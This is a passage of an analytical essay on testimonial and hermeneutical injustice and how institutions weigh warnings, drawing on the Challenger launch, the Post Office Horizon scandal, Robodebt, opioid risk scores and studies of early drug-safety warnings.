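Anderson argues in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions* (2012) that individual fairness is not enough and that the systems for gathering and assessing testimony must also be just. Christman's *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson* lists the three causes of unequal credibility that Anderson thinks need a structural remedy: groups' unequal access to the markers of credibility, such as education; ethnocentrism, or favouring one's own group; and "shared reality bias", in which people who spend time together come to see things the same way.

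Each of these can do damage without anyone behaving badly. Trusting people with relevant degrees is often sensible, but it lowers the credibility of any group with little access to universities. A safety team whose members all trained at the same few places and eat lunch together may doubt an outside warning only because none of their colleagues has said anything like it. Anderson's remedy is integration, which means bringing different people and institutions into the same inquiry. Christman agrees that structural remedies are necessary but warns that they fail when the people who must carry them out see no point in them. His example is affirmative action in the United States, where many white people's resentment has made the policies less effective.

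Carel and Kidd (2021), in *Institutional Opacity, Epistemic Vulnerability, and Institutional Testimonial Justice*, describe opacity as a further cause. An institution is opaque when its users, or even its staff, cannot work out how it operates. They don't know where reports go, who reads them, or what wording would make someone take a report seriously. Some opacity is unavoidable in any large organisation, but it does most harm to people who are already ill, poor or frightened.

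Someone who is confused by an institution's process for reporting warnings may leave out what the institution needs to know, get no answer, and become angry. Staff then call her difficult and take her even less seriously. If they believe they have made the process clear to everyone, they will blame her for the confusion. Staff can have the same problem when they pass questions up to their managers and get no answer.

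Carel and Kidd cite the UK Home Office's treatment of the Windrush generation as an example of an institution that would not listen. These people had come to Britain from the Caribbean between 1948 and 1971. The Home Office denied many of them their legal rights, and Britain expelled many of them. An official review in 2020 found a defensive culture at the Home Office that often "defends, deflects and dismisses criticism".

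Carel and Kidd want institutions to ask users what they need, adapt their requirements to the person, and start from a position of trust. They suggest, for example, a home visit for someone too ill to come to an office. Institutions that start from trust will spend time on some reports that are wrong. Trusting a wrong report does little harm if it leads only to a phone call, but it could do a lot of harm if it leads to an accusation against somebody else.

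### Harms without a name, and warnings nobody gives

Erin Kidd (2021) recounts in *Seeking Epistemic Justice in the Work of Theology* that in the early 1970s, Carmita Wood's boss at a Cornell University physics laboratory repeatedly leered at her and groped her. Wood developed anxiety and physical pain, and eventually left. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had to say why she had left and could cite only personal reasons. Officials turned her down. The term "sexual harassment" came into use after Wood and other women compared their experiences and looked for a name for them.

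Fricker uses Wood's story to explain hermeneutical injustice, in which someone cannot make a harm understood because there is no shared concept for it. The concept is missing because her group has been excluded from helping to form such concepts. Wood knew that her boss was treating her badly. But women had little influence over the law, management and the press, which might have spread a concept like sexual harassment, so people had only words like "flirting" for what he did. Even an unprejudiced claims officer could have read her form and seen no reason to pay.

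Early users of any new technology may also lack words for what it does to them, but that alone is not an injustice, because everyone else lacks the words too. It becomes one if those who decide which harms to name and count exclude the people who suffer them from that decision. Suppose a company's complaint form offers only "billing", "technical fault" and "offensive content". A woman who wants to report that her husband now consults a chatbot before every conversation with her must choose the wrong category or give up. A free-text box would let her report it, provided that somebody reads the answers.

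Christman points out a difficulty with asking hearers to be more sensitive to harms that have no name yet. Until people have settled whether something is a harm, a hearer can't tell whether a speaker is describing a real harm that others don't yet understand or only pleading for special treatment. His example is people who feel that a healthy limb is not part of their body and ask surgeons to remove it. He doesn't know whether doctors who refuse are being insensitive, and he thinks the answer depends on how people come to understand such requests. It would therefore be a mistake to treat every unfamiliar complaint as a case like Carmita Wood's, but an institution can keep the complaint in the speaker's own words and review it when similar ones arrive.

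Some people decide not to give a warning. The philosopher Kristie Dotson describes "testimonial smothering", in which a speaker limits her testimony to what she thinks her audience can understand. This happens when saying the rest would be risky and the audience has shown a harmful ignorance of the subject. In one of Dotson's examples, a Black woman tells a white stranger that she is researching how to raise Black sons. The stranger asks how that differs from raising white sons, and the woman politely ends the conversation.

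Smothering can make harm look rarer and milder in an institution's records than it is. A man who believed for a month that a chatbot was conscious may tell the company only that the app kept him up at night, because he expects the support agent to laugh at the rest. The company will then record a serious harm as a minor one. If enough people do this, or stop writing in, complaints about serious harm will fall, and the company may conclude that its product has become safer.

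### The night before Challenger

Institutions can also disbelieve a true warning without being prejudiced against the people giving it. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had argued against launching in the cold forecast for the morning. They correctly feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would be too stiff to hold back hot gas.

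Thiokol's engineers recommended delaying the launch of the space shuttle Challenger until it was at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the seals on the coldest previous launch. Hot gas had leaked past the seals on that flight, and one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had seen the soot it left. But gas had also leaked on a launch at 75 degrees, and NASA managers asked for data showing that cold made the problem worse. Boisjoly later told the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, that he couldn't quantify his concern. He knew only that a colder launch was "away from goodness". After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and recommended the launch.

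Boisjoly also told the commission that the burden of proof was reversed that night. Engineers normally had to show that the shuttle was safe to fly, but this time he felt they had to prove it was unsafe. When neither side can prove its case, the side with the burden of proof loses, so the reversal may have mattered as much as anything in the engineers' charts.

The engineers could have made a stronger case with data they already had. They discussed only the flights with seal damage, which showed no clear pattern with temperature. The Rogers Commission later added the flights without damage and found that heat or gas had affected the seals on all four flights at 63 degrees or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above. Nobody on the call made that comparison. The managers' request for numbers was reasonable, but they should have delayed the launch while somebody looked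 for them, instead of treating the lack of an answer as a reason to launch.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights that returned safely, and each time engineers and managers judged the damage an acceptable risk, until it no longer alarmed them. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. She also found that people at NASA and Thiokol shared an engineering culture in which a good argument needed numbers. Boisjoly's observation of the soot was real evidence, but it was weak by that standard, which he himself accepted.

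Nobody on the call seems to have doubted Boisjoly because of his social identity. His warning was still given less credibility than the flight record supported, so he suffered a credibility deficit but not testimonial injustice in Fricker's central sense. The testers who had only a feeling about ChatGPT's April 2025 update were in a similar position.

### Does the idea fit well-placed professionals?

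Many people who warn about AI are engineers, researchers or doctors with good jobs and influential friends. They seem to belong in a different category from Duwayne Brooks, which might suggest that Fricker's theory is of little use here.

Fricker allows for prejudice against professionals. She describes journal referees who are dogmatically opposed to a research method and so underrate everyone who uses it, and a conference where scientists dismiss philosophers of science as out of touch. She calls these injustices incidental because the prejudice doesn't also disadvantage its victims in court or the housing market. Such injustices can still ruin a career. A safety researcher could face the same treatment at a company whose engineers think safety researchers always worry.

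A professional can also face the ordinary, systematic kind of disbelief. *The unheard path*, a study of unpaid carers, describes a former nurse whom medical professionals dismissed as an "anxious" mother. Once they saw her as a mother, they disregarded her training. Pettigrew observes that people who give a female engineer or pilot less credence than a male one usually still recognise that she knows more than they do. People can therefore respect someone's expertise and still give her less credibility than she has earned.

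Sometimes the prejudice is against what the speaker says. Lowe (2024) argues in *Testimonial Injustice and the Ideology Which Produces It* that this is common enough that reducing prejudice against speakers will not solve the problem. Pettigrew makes a related point about *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which an all-white jury convicts Tom Robinson, an innocent Black man, of rape. Fricker treats the verdict as a model case of testimonial injustice. Pettigrew thinks the jurors may have judged Robinson's honesty as they would any other defendant's, expecting him to tell the truth if innocent and to lie if guilty. Their racism had already convinced them that a Black man was likely to commit rape and unlikely to feel simple pity for a white woman, so they would have found his story incredible whoever told it.

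Company executives who think their product is very unlikely to make anyone delusional may hear a psychiatrist report three such patients, believe she is honest and competent, and still conclude that she must be mistaken. Their error is that they underestimated the likelihood of the harm before they heard her report, so improving their opinion of psychiatrists wouldn't help.

The objection is partly right. Many ignored professionals suffer a credibility deficit, but fewer suffer testimonial injustice, and using the second term for every overruled expert would hide what was distinctive about the treatment of Brooks. Some overruled experts don't suffer a credibility deficit either, such as a researcher who predicts an unprecedented harm on gut feeling alone, even if the harm later happens.

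### Can hearers correct their own bias?

Fricker's main remedy is a personal virtue. A hearer should recognise that prejudice may be affecting his judgement and raise his estimate of the speaker's credibility to what it would have been without the prejudice. If he can't tell how far to raise it, he should look for more evidence or reserve judgement.

Sherman (2016), in *There's No Justice*, doubts that any such stable virtue exists, and argues that even if it does, Fricker's account gives poor guidance on how to avoid injustice. As Alfano (2015) summarises the difficulty in *Becoming Less Unreasonable*, everyone thinks they give other people the right amount of credence, because anyone who thought it too low would already have raised it. People are also unaware of many of their biases, so a hearer who tries to correct for them won't know when or by how much. Alfano thinks the hearer will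 almost certainly correct too little, because people who adjust an initial estimate tend to stop too soon.

People can also overcorrect. If Cal raised his confidence by 15 percentage points whenever a woman told him something, he would be right about Elspeth's directions but would overrate every woman he already judged fairly. An institution that did the same would raise more false alarms.

Alfano suggests that people change their surroundings instead of relying on willpower, for example by asking a friend to confront them when they seem biased. In *The Inevitability of Aiming for Virtue*, Madva defends Fricker's proposal that individuals cultivate these virtues. The two approaches are compatible, since somebody has to care enough about fairness to ask the friend. But an institution that handles thousands of warnings can't depend on each reviewer noticing their own prejudice. Sherman's argument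 is a good reason for it to rely mainly on fixed procedures.

A procedure can make an institution act on a warning even when the person who hears it doesn't believe the speaker. Pettigrew's police officer doesn't believe the woman, but a patrol goes to her house anyway because the protocol requires it. Under Martha's Rule, a family can likewise get a review even when the ward's staff think nothing is wrong.

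Procedures can also be unfair or badly designed. Fricker gives the example of a job's height requirement, which excludes more people from some ethnic groups than from others even if nobody intends it. The discussion before the Challenger launch was part of a formal process for deciding whether to fly, and its participants shared a rule that an argument needed numbers. A company that writes a procedure for warnings therefore has to decide in advance how to handle a worry that nobody can quantify yet. It could, for example, postpone the final decision until somebody has looked for the missing evidence.

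## What happens when an institution trusts its computer over the person complaining?

People who complain about an automated system often lack firsthand evidence like the soot Roger Boisjoly saw, because the same system produces the records that others use to judge the complaint. For example, if a student denies that a chatbot wrote her essay, the only evidence against her may be a score from the detection software she says is wrong.

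When a record and a person directly contradict each other, believing one more means believing the other less. Suppose the evidence supports 70 per cent confidence in the record and 30 per cent in the person. A hearer who is 98 per cent sure of the record gives it a credibility excess, meaning more belief than the evidence supports, and has only 2 per cent confidence left for the person. The hearer can make this mistake just by trusting the computer too much, without any prejudice against the person.

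### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, a system built by Fujitsu and its subsidiary ICL, in its branches. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not AI. It used each branch's sales, payments and cash deliveries to calculate how much money the branch should hold. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, then counted what they had. If they had less than Horizon's total, the Post Office expected them to pay the shortfall.

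A shortfall can result from theft, a miscount or a wrong total on the computer. In 2015, at Dalmellington in Scotland, someone recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash, saw that the screen hadn't moved on, and kept pressing the key. Horizon counted the delivery four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short although no money was missing.

Sub-postmasters who rang the helpline about shortfalls they couldn't explain got little help. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, has said that a shortfall of about £2,000 doubled on the screen as she followed the helpline's instructions. She and many others remember staff telling them that nobody else had this problem. That was false, and it kept callers from learning that others were making similar complaints.

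A sub-postmaster with an unexplained shortfall couldn't open for the next accounting period unless she paid it or signed accounts showing money she didn't have. Many people emptied their savings to pay. Those who signed risked a charge of false accounting. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, so the organisation that claimed to have lost the money also investigated the suspects.

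The Post Office charged Hamilton with stealing about £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. It then agreed to drop the theft charge if she admitted false accounting and did not blame Horizon. She pleaded guilty to false accounting. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for Horizon's data and got only part of it, so her expert could suggest how the software might have failed but couldn't show that it had. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

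More than 500 sub-postmasters eventually sued the Post Office, and in 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Hamilton's and Misra's. It said the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof". Boisjoly felt the same thing had happened the night before the Challenger launch. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

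Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions. The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, put the number convicted at about 1,000. The first volume of its final report, published in July 2025, highlights the human impact, as Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes. Williams reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. He concluded that some Post Office employees, senior and junior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

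The Horizon scandal was only partly a case of trusting a computer too much. Jurors, neighbours and many of the Post Office's own staff believed Horizon's figures, but other people had good reason to doubt them and kept quiet. Better rules for weighing evidence can help with misplaced trust, but they do much less when an institution hides its list of known bugs.

### The presumption that computers work

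Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone who relied on computer evidence in an English criminal court to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it was operating properly at the time, and that any faults had not affected its output. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, gave this history in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission. Since then, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

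A defendant can rebut the presumption, but an article in Computer Weekly argues that the evidence she needs is unlikely to be available without access to the system. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), from IALS, a legal research institute in London, adds that judges often refuse to order the other side to disclose such material. She may therefore need the computer's records to show that it was wrong, but be unable to get them unless she first gives a reason to think it was wrong.

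The presumption's role in causing the Horizon convictions is less clear. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports the government's view that the cause was a deliberate failure to examine and disclose evidence, which a different presumption would not have prevented. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a post on the Post Office Scandal blog, says its writer knows of no sub-postmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption in court. Many defendants pleaded guilty before a judge could have applied it. Section 69 might not have protected the others either, since the Post Office was already assuring courts that Horizon was robust and would probably have signed whatever the section required. The presumption may have had its main effect earlier, by letting prosecutors treat Horizon's total as a real loss without first finding out what had gone wrong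 with the software at other branches.

### Where reform stands in 2026

Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to restore section 69 in February 2026, then withdrew it. In March she proposed a milder version. According to Parallel Parliament, it would have abolished the presumption and allowed computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Chakrabarti withdrew this version too, after the minister indicated that she would rather deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases.

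The main objection to reform is that nearly every criminal case now involves a computer, even if it is only a phone that stored a text message. Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, replied that France, Germany and India all demand more proof of reliability than England does and that their criminal courts "have not ground to a halt". That is some evidence that stricter rules are workable, but a one-line summary of another country's law doesn't show how often its courts enforce them.

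A narrower rule would avoid much of the difficulty. The ministry wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records, according to the Expert Witness Institute's notice *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Such a rule would cover Horizon's totals but not a stored text message. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, argued that prosecutors should bear the burden of showing reliability, especially when an AI system is opaque.

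Reform has been slow. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. The committee approved only draft rule changes on hearsay and computer evidence, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had pressed for reform. Its next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect in October and do not mention computer evidence, so the presumption still applies.

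American courts have not settled the question either. A proposed federal rule would hold some machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard for expert witnesses. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action on it for now. Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026), however, has included a rule on such evidence since March.

### A true record and a false inference

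Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simpler arithmetic than Horizon and no AI, but it led to far more false accusations. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight. To check these reports, the government divided each person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for each fortnight.

Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. Averaged over the year, her income was A$500 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden that much every fortnight she was on benefits. She then had to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from an employer she had left years before. The government unlawfully took about A$750 million from some 380,000 people this way. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "a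 crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The tax records behind Robodebt were mostly accurate, whereas Horizon's totals were sometimes wrong. Robodebt's error was to divide a correct yearly income by 26 and treat the result as what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. An official who checked only the income data would have found nothing wrong. Machine learning relies on inferences from general patterns to particular people, which are usually much harder to inspect than that division.

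### Scores that lower a patient's credibility

In the United States, many doctors deciding whether to prescribe opioids can see a computer-generated score for the patient's risk of misusing them. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, argues that doctors treat these scores as "markers of trustworthiness", or signs of whether to believe someone. Doctors hardly need such signs when an X-ray shows a broken bone, but chronic pain often has no visible cause. They then have to rely on the patient's word, and a high score can lead them to give it much less weight.

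In July 2020 a hospital discharged a woman named Kathryn while her condition was still precarious, and a doctor told her that she probably didn't know how high some of her risk scores were. Pharmacies then refused to serve her. She knew that she had never misused drugs, but saying so made no difference. The journalist Maia Szalavitz, who told Kathryn's story in Wired, reported that the scores were probably high because vets had prescribed medicines for her dogs in her name. The scores are supposed to help a doctor start a conversation with the patient, and a doctor who had asked Kathryn about the prescriptions might have quickly cleared up the mistake.

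Pozzi gives several reasons why doctors may trust the scores too much. The company that owns the software won't reveal which facts go into a score or how much each one counts. Some likely inputs, such as criminal history, count against groups the police watch more closely. The scores also rest on patterns across a population, and Pozzi objects to applying them to one person without considering her circumstances. A population pattern can still be some evidence about an individual, just as Martha's Rule figures are some evidence about the next caller, but it becomes a poor guide when the doctor lets it outweigh better evidence the patient could supply.

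To show that doctors do this, Pozzi cites interviews in which clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying profiles in drug-monitoring databases, except for acute conditions they could verify. The interviews only partly support the claim, because a profile can show actual past prescriptions, which a doctor has more reason to trust than a score nobody can explain.

Pozzi accepts that doctors need not believe everything patients say, and that doctors can be biased even without software. In a published reply, the psychiatrist George Gillett questioned whether an inaccurate clinician is better than an inaccurate model, and suggested that machine learning could help patients convey information instead of silencing them. Pozzi's paper contains a partial answer to Gillett's question. A second doctor can correct the first one's prejudice, but a patient with a wrong score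 has the same score wherever she goes. That is a good reason to worry about how far an error spreads, but it doesn't show whether doctors or software make more errors, and Pozzi gives no error rate for either.

It is also doubtful that Kathryn suffered testimonial injustice in Fricker's central sense. If her dogs' medicines explain the score, her doctors doubted her because they trusted the software too much, not because they were prejudiced about her social identity. The term fits much better when a patient's score is high because the police often stop people in her neighbourhood.

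### Bypassing, diminishing and impugning testimony

*Testimonial Injustice in Governmental AI Systems* (2023), a book chapter from the University of Bath, looks at government systems that test or contest what people say about themselves. It identifies three manoeuvres. Roughly, officials can use a system to bypass a person's testimony (obviation), make it count for less (diminishment) or challenge it directly (impugnment).

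Robodebt was not AI, but it illustrates obviation because officials already had people's own fortnightly reports and replaced them with an average. Kathryn's score diminished her testimony, since she could still speak but her doctors gave her word little weight. iBorderCtrl, a project funded by the European Union, illustrates impugnment. It tested software meant to detect from travellers' faces whether they were lying to border guards. If a traveller protests that she is telling the truth, her protest only gives the software more to analyse.

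The chapter argues that more virtuous practice will not easily fix these injustices and that they need a different kind of governance. This seems right, particularly for obviation. Fricker's remedy is for hearers to notice and correct for their own prejudice, but when software issues a debt notice without asking the debtor anything, there is no hearer to do this.

Miragoli (2024), in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, also argues that machine-learning systems tend to treat information as relevant only if it is statistically common. In his invented example, an automated procedure rejects an asylum seeker whose story is true. If he is right, software that sorts complaints will do worst with the first report of a new harm, because its training data contains nothing similar. The argument applies best to models that score new cases by their resemblance to old ones. A modern language model can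 often interpret a complaint unlike any in its training data, but somebody would still have to check that it doesn't file unusual complaints under "other".

### When the record deserves more belief

None of this means that people are generally more reliable than records. In 2021, Parry, Davidson and colleagues combined studies that compared people's reports of their phone and other digital media use with software logs. The correlation was only 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. If a mother says her son talked to a chatbot for six hours a night and the company's log shows two, the log is probably more accurate.

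A system that is nearly always right can still be wrong in most of the cases that people dispute. Imagine 10,000 branches that each balance their accounts once a month, using software that creates a false shortfall in one balance out of every thousand. That makes 120 false shortfalls a year. If another 60 sub-postmasters a year steal money and claim they can't explain the gap, then two thirds of the people who say they can't explain a shortfall are innocent. An institution therefore needs to know the error rate among disputed cases, which it can estimate by thoroughly investigating a random sample of them.

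How much an institution should trust a record also depends on the type of record. A chat log captures what a user typed, and little can go wrong unless entries are missing or altered. Horizon's totals depended on a long series of calculations, and an opioid score is a prediction that may rest on someone else's prescriptions. Each added step can introduce an error. A record is also evidence only of what it measures. OpenAI's favourable test results in April 2025, for instance, were not evidence about qualities the tests left out.

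Someone outside the institution should be able to check the original logs. In the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a glitch could argue her case without proper access to the system. The Post Office could obtain detailed logs from Fujitsu but often prosecuted people without them. An institution's confidence in a record is very weak evidence that the record is right if the institution could easily check it and chooses not to. A company could let users download their own conversations, and could also keep a copy that its staff cannot alter.

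The 2020 recommendations that IALS published propose a way to test computer evidence in court without a long hearing every time. The party relying on a computer would first disclose documents showing the computer's known errors and how its owners manage it. That party would have to prove more only if the documents revealed a problem that could matter. The same two steps would suit a company's complaints desk, which could check its list of known faults before telling a user she must be mistaken.

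Matching complaints are strong evidence when they come from people who have had no contact with each other. One sub-postmaster with an odd shortfall might be a thief, but it would be strange for hundreds of strangers to invent the same fault. Complaints made after the story is in the news are weaker evidence, because honest people may blame the computer for their own mistakes and thieves can use the reported fault as an excuse. An institution should log early complaints with their dates and compare them before the publicity starts. It can also check whether unexplained losses became more common after a new system arrived.

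Sometimes too little of the record survives for any of these checks. Before Horizon, some branches used Capture, a program that came on floppy disks. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March that when he first raised the matter, the Post Office had said it held no information on Capture, so campaigners and former users had to piece together how it worked. The Post Office was nevertheless opposing the first appeal against a Capture conviction. The woman it had prosecuted was dead, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result. In June, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reported that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe. When the evidence is gone, the result depends largely on who bears the burden of proof, and it is hard to see why that burden should fall on the person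 who never controlled the records.

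## How often are early warnings right, and what do false alarms cost?

Doctors have long used medical journals to warn each other about drugs, often after seeing a single patient fall ill. A few researchers have checked years later how many of those warnings were right. An institution can use these figures as a starting point for judging a new warning, provided it knows what they measure.

### First reports of side effects

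Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, searched the 1963 issues of four leading journals and found 52 reports that seemed to be the first alert to a side effect. Five were deliberate studies. The other 47 were anecdotes, in which a doctor described one or a few patients who became ill after taking a drug. Venning, a medical officer at the British health department, then searched textbooks, databases and the department's own files to see whether evidence from the next 18 years had confirmed them.

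Of the 47 anecdotes, 35 were right (74 per cent), but 28 of the 35 had been convincing from the start. Some patients had collapsed at once, or reacted at the spot where the drug went in. Others fell ill again when a doctor restarted the drug, a test known as rechallenge. In one report, five patients developed Fanconi syndrome, a rare kidney disorder, after taking degraded tetracycline. Few people take degraded tetracycline and few get Fanconi syndrome, so five cases of both were unlikely to be a coincidence.

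Nineteen anecdotes had no such support, and only seven (37 per cent) later proved correct. One of the seven was a warning that the contraceptive pill could cause heart attacks. Researchers took seven years to verify it, and it was not generally accepted until 13 years after the original report.

The 12 that nobody verified may not all have been false alarms. Eight involved rare conditions, mostly blood disorders, and no further case appeared in print, so either the doctor was wrong or the reaction is extremely rare. The other four involved common conditions, such as hair loss in women on the pill. More reports of hair loss followed, but Venning didn't count them as confirmation because many women lose hair anyway. Complaints that a chatbot caused insomnia or depression have the same problem. More complaints can't show whether the chatbot is the cause unless someone compares its users with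 similar non-users.

Venning concluded that regulators could not act on the weaker kind of warning, since about two thirds might be false. These warnings were still well worth checking, because a one-in-three chance of finding an unknown side effect easily justifies a few months of research.

### Warnings that nobody checked

Most warnings don't get detailed research. In 2006 the pharmacologist Yoon Loke and his colleagues followed up 63 suspected side effects that doctors had reported in journals in 1997, and found that controlled studies had supported only three. A later paper, Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja's *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (2024), reports that 52 of the 63 had received no detailed evaluation almost six years after publication. Meanwhile, a drug reference work had added 15 of the suspected reactions, although follow-up studies had confirmed only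 one of those.

Loke's team counted three of 63 warnings as confirmed, about 5 per cent, compared with Venning's 74 per cent. The share that were true is unknown, because 52 were never examined. Loke's team also required a controlled study, whereas Venning accepted a good argument from pharmacology and gave the reports three times as long to be confirmed.

Russmann (2006), in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions do what they are supposed to do*, replied that Loke's team had judged case reports by the wrong standard. Case reports are meant to flag most real side effects cheaply, and formal studies can then separate these from the false alarms. This is a fair defence, but it depends on someone doing the formal studies, and Russmann agreed that more of the money should go to them.

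The problem seems to be at least as bad for warnings from software. Loke and colleagues looked at 56 new signals that researchers had published between 2017 and 2021 after searching databases of side-effect reports for drugs with an unusually large share of reports about some event. No later study had confirmed any of the 56, and one had found evidence against a suspected link between antiviral drugs and miscarriage. An online calculator can produce such a signal in seconds, and a researcher who runs hundreds of comparisons will find some that look alarming by chance. A company that used software to search millions of conversations for worrying patterns would have the same problem.

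Warnings that a regulator has already screened do better. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) counted 603 potential signals that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took from its reporting system between 2008 and 2019. By the end of 2021 the agency had resolved 413 and had acted on 322 of those (78 per cent), nearly always by changing the drug's label. In a sample of the resolved signals, 57 had relevant published studies, but only 17 of those had a study that supported what the FDA did. The agency may have had better evidence that it didn't publish. If it didn't, the 78 per cent is a better guide to how often warnings persuaded the FDA than to how often they were true.

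In *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update*, Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues (2018) examined which drug safety warnings, or "signals", persuade European regulators. Of 172 signals, 101 led to a change in the drug's official information. The proportion was 73 per cent for signals with a plausible mechanism and 39 per cent for those without one. Of the 20 signals supported by three or more kinds of evidence, 18 led to a change. An unusually high number of reports made no clear difference, and 43 per cent of the signals that led to a change rested on individual case reports alone.

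Warnings about serious conditions also succeeded more often. Some serious conditions are typical drug reactions, which would explain part of this. The regulators may also have accepted weaker evidence when the possible harm was greater. That would be sensible, but it would make their decisions a poorer measure of which warnings were true.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Environmental regulators have argued about false alarms for decades. The first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2001, covered 14 hazards, including asbestos, for which the first clear warning came in 1898. All 14 cases were misses. The editors had invited industry representatives to suggest cases in which precaution proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples.

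In the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap. For their chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, they collected 88 cases that critics had described as overreactions. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk was not there. A decision to study a risk further didn't count as action. The chapter's list of cases breaks down as follows.

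| How Hansen and Tickner classed the case | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The science was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No regulator acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

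The other three false alarms were about the sweetener saccharin, the safety of irradiated food, and a disease of maize. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with misses, and that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution.

The review is good evidence that people call warnings false too soon, since nearly a third of the supposed overreactions concerned real dangers, such as lung cancer from passive smoking. It is much weaker evidence that false alarms are rare. Of the 88 false alarms that critics alleged, four met a strict definition, but nobody counted how many warnings or regulations there had been in total.

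The definition also makes a false alarm very hard to prove. Scientists can rarely show that something is harmless, and Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. A false warning can therefore stay in the "unsettled" group forever.

The definition also leaves out false alarms that did harm without any action by regulators. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, and autism in 12 children. Large studies found no link. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner class the scare as an "unregulated alarm", but many British parents refused the vaccine and vaccination rates fell. Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, is in the same group. Its maker stopped selling it in 1983 because of lawsuits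 alleging birth defects, although studies did not support the claim. American women went without the drug for 30 years, until the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

### Starting from the disasters

A year after counting the 1963 reports, Venning published *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III* (1983), which took 18 important side effects that everyone by then accepted and looked for the first warning of each. That warning was almost always an anecdote.

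The second study shows that most real side effects are first reported as anecdotes, but not that most anecdotes turn out to be right. Similarly, even if cracks appeared before every bridge collapse in a country over the past century, an engineer who hears about a crack can't tell how likely a collapse is without also knowing how many cracked bridges are still standing.

The main criticism of lists of ignored warnings is that they include only warnings that proved true. The preface to the 2001 volume of *Late lessons* describes its cases as "well-known hazards", which excludes any suspected hazard that turned out not to exist. Such a list can show how institutions put off acting on a true warning, but not how often warnings are true or whether an institution that heeded every similar warning would have done more good than harm.

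Hindsight bias adds to the problem. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them who had supposedly won. Those people rated that result as much more likely than other readers did. In a further experiment, people who had been told a result still rated it as more likely, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

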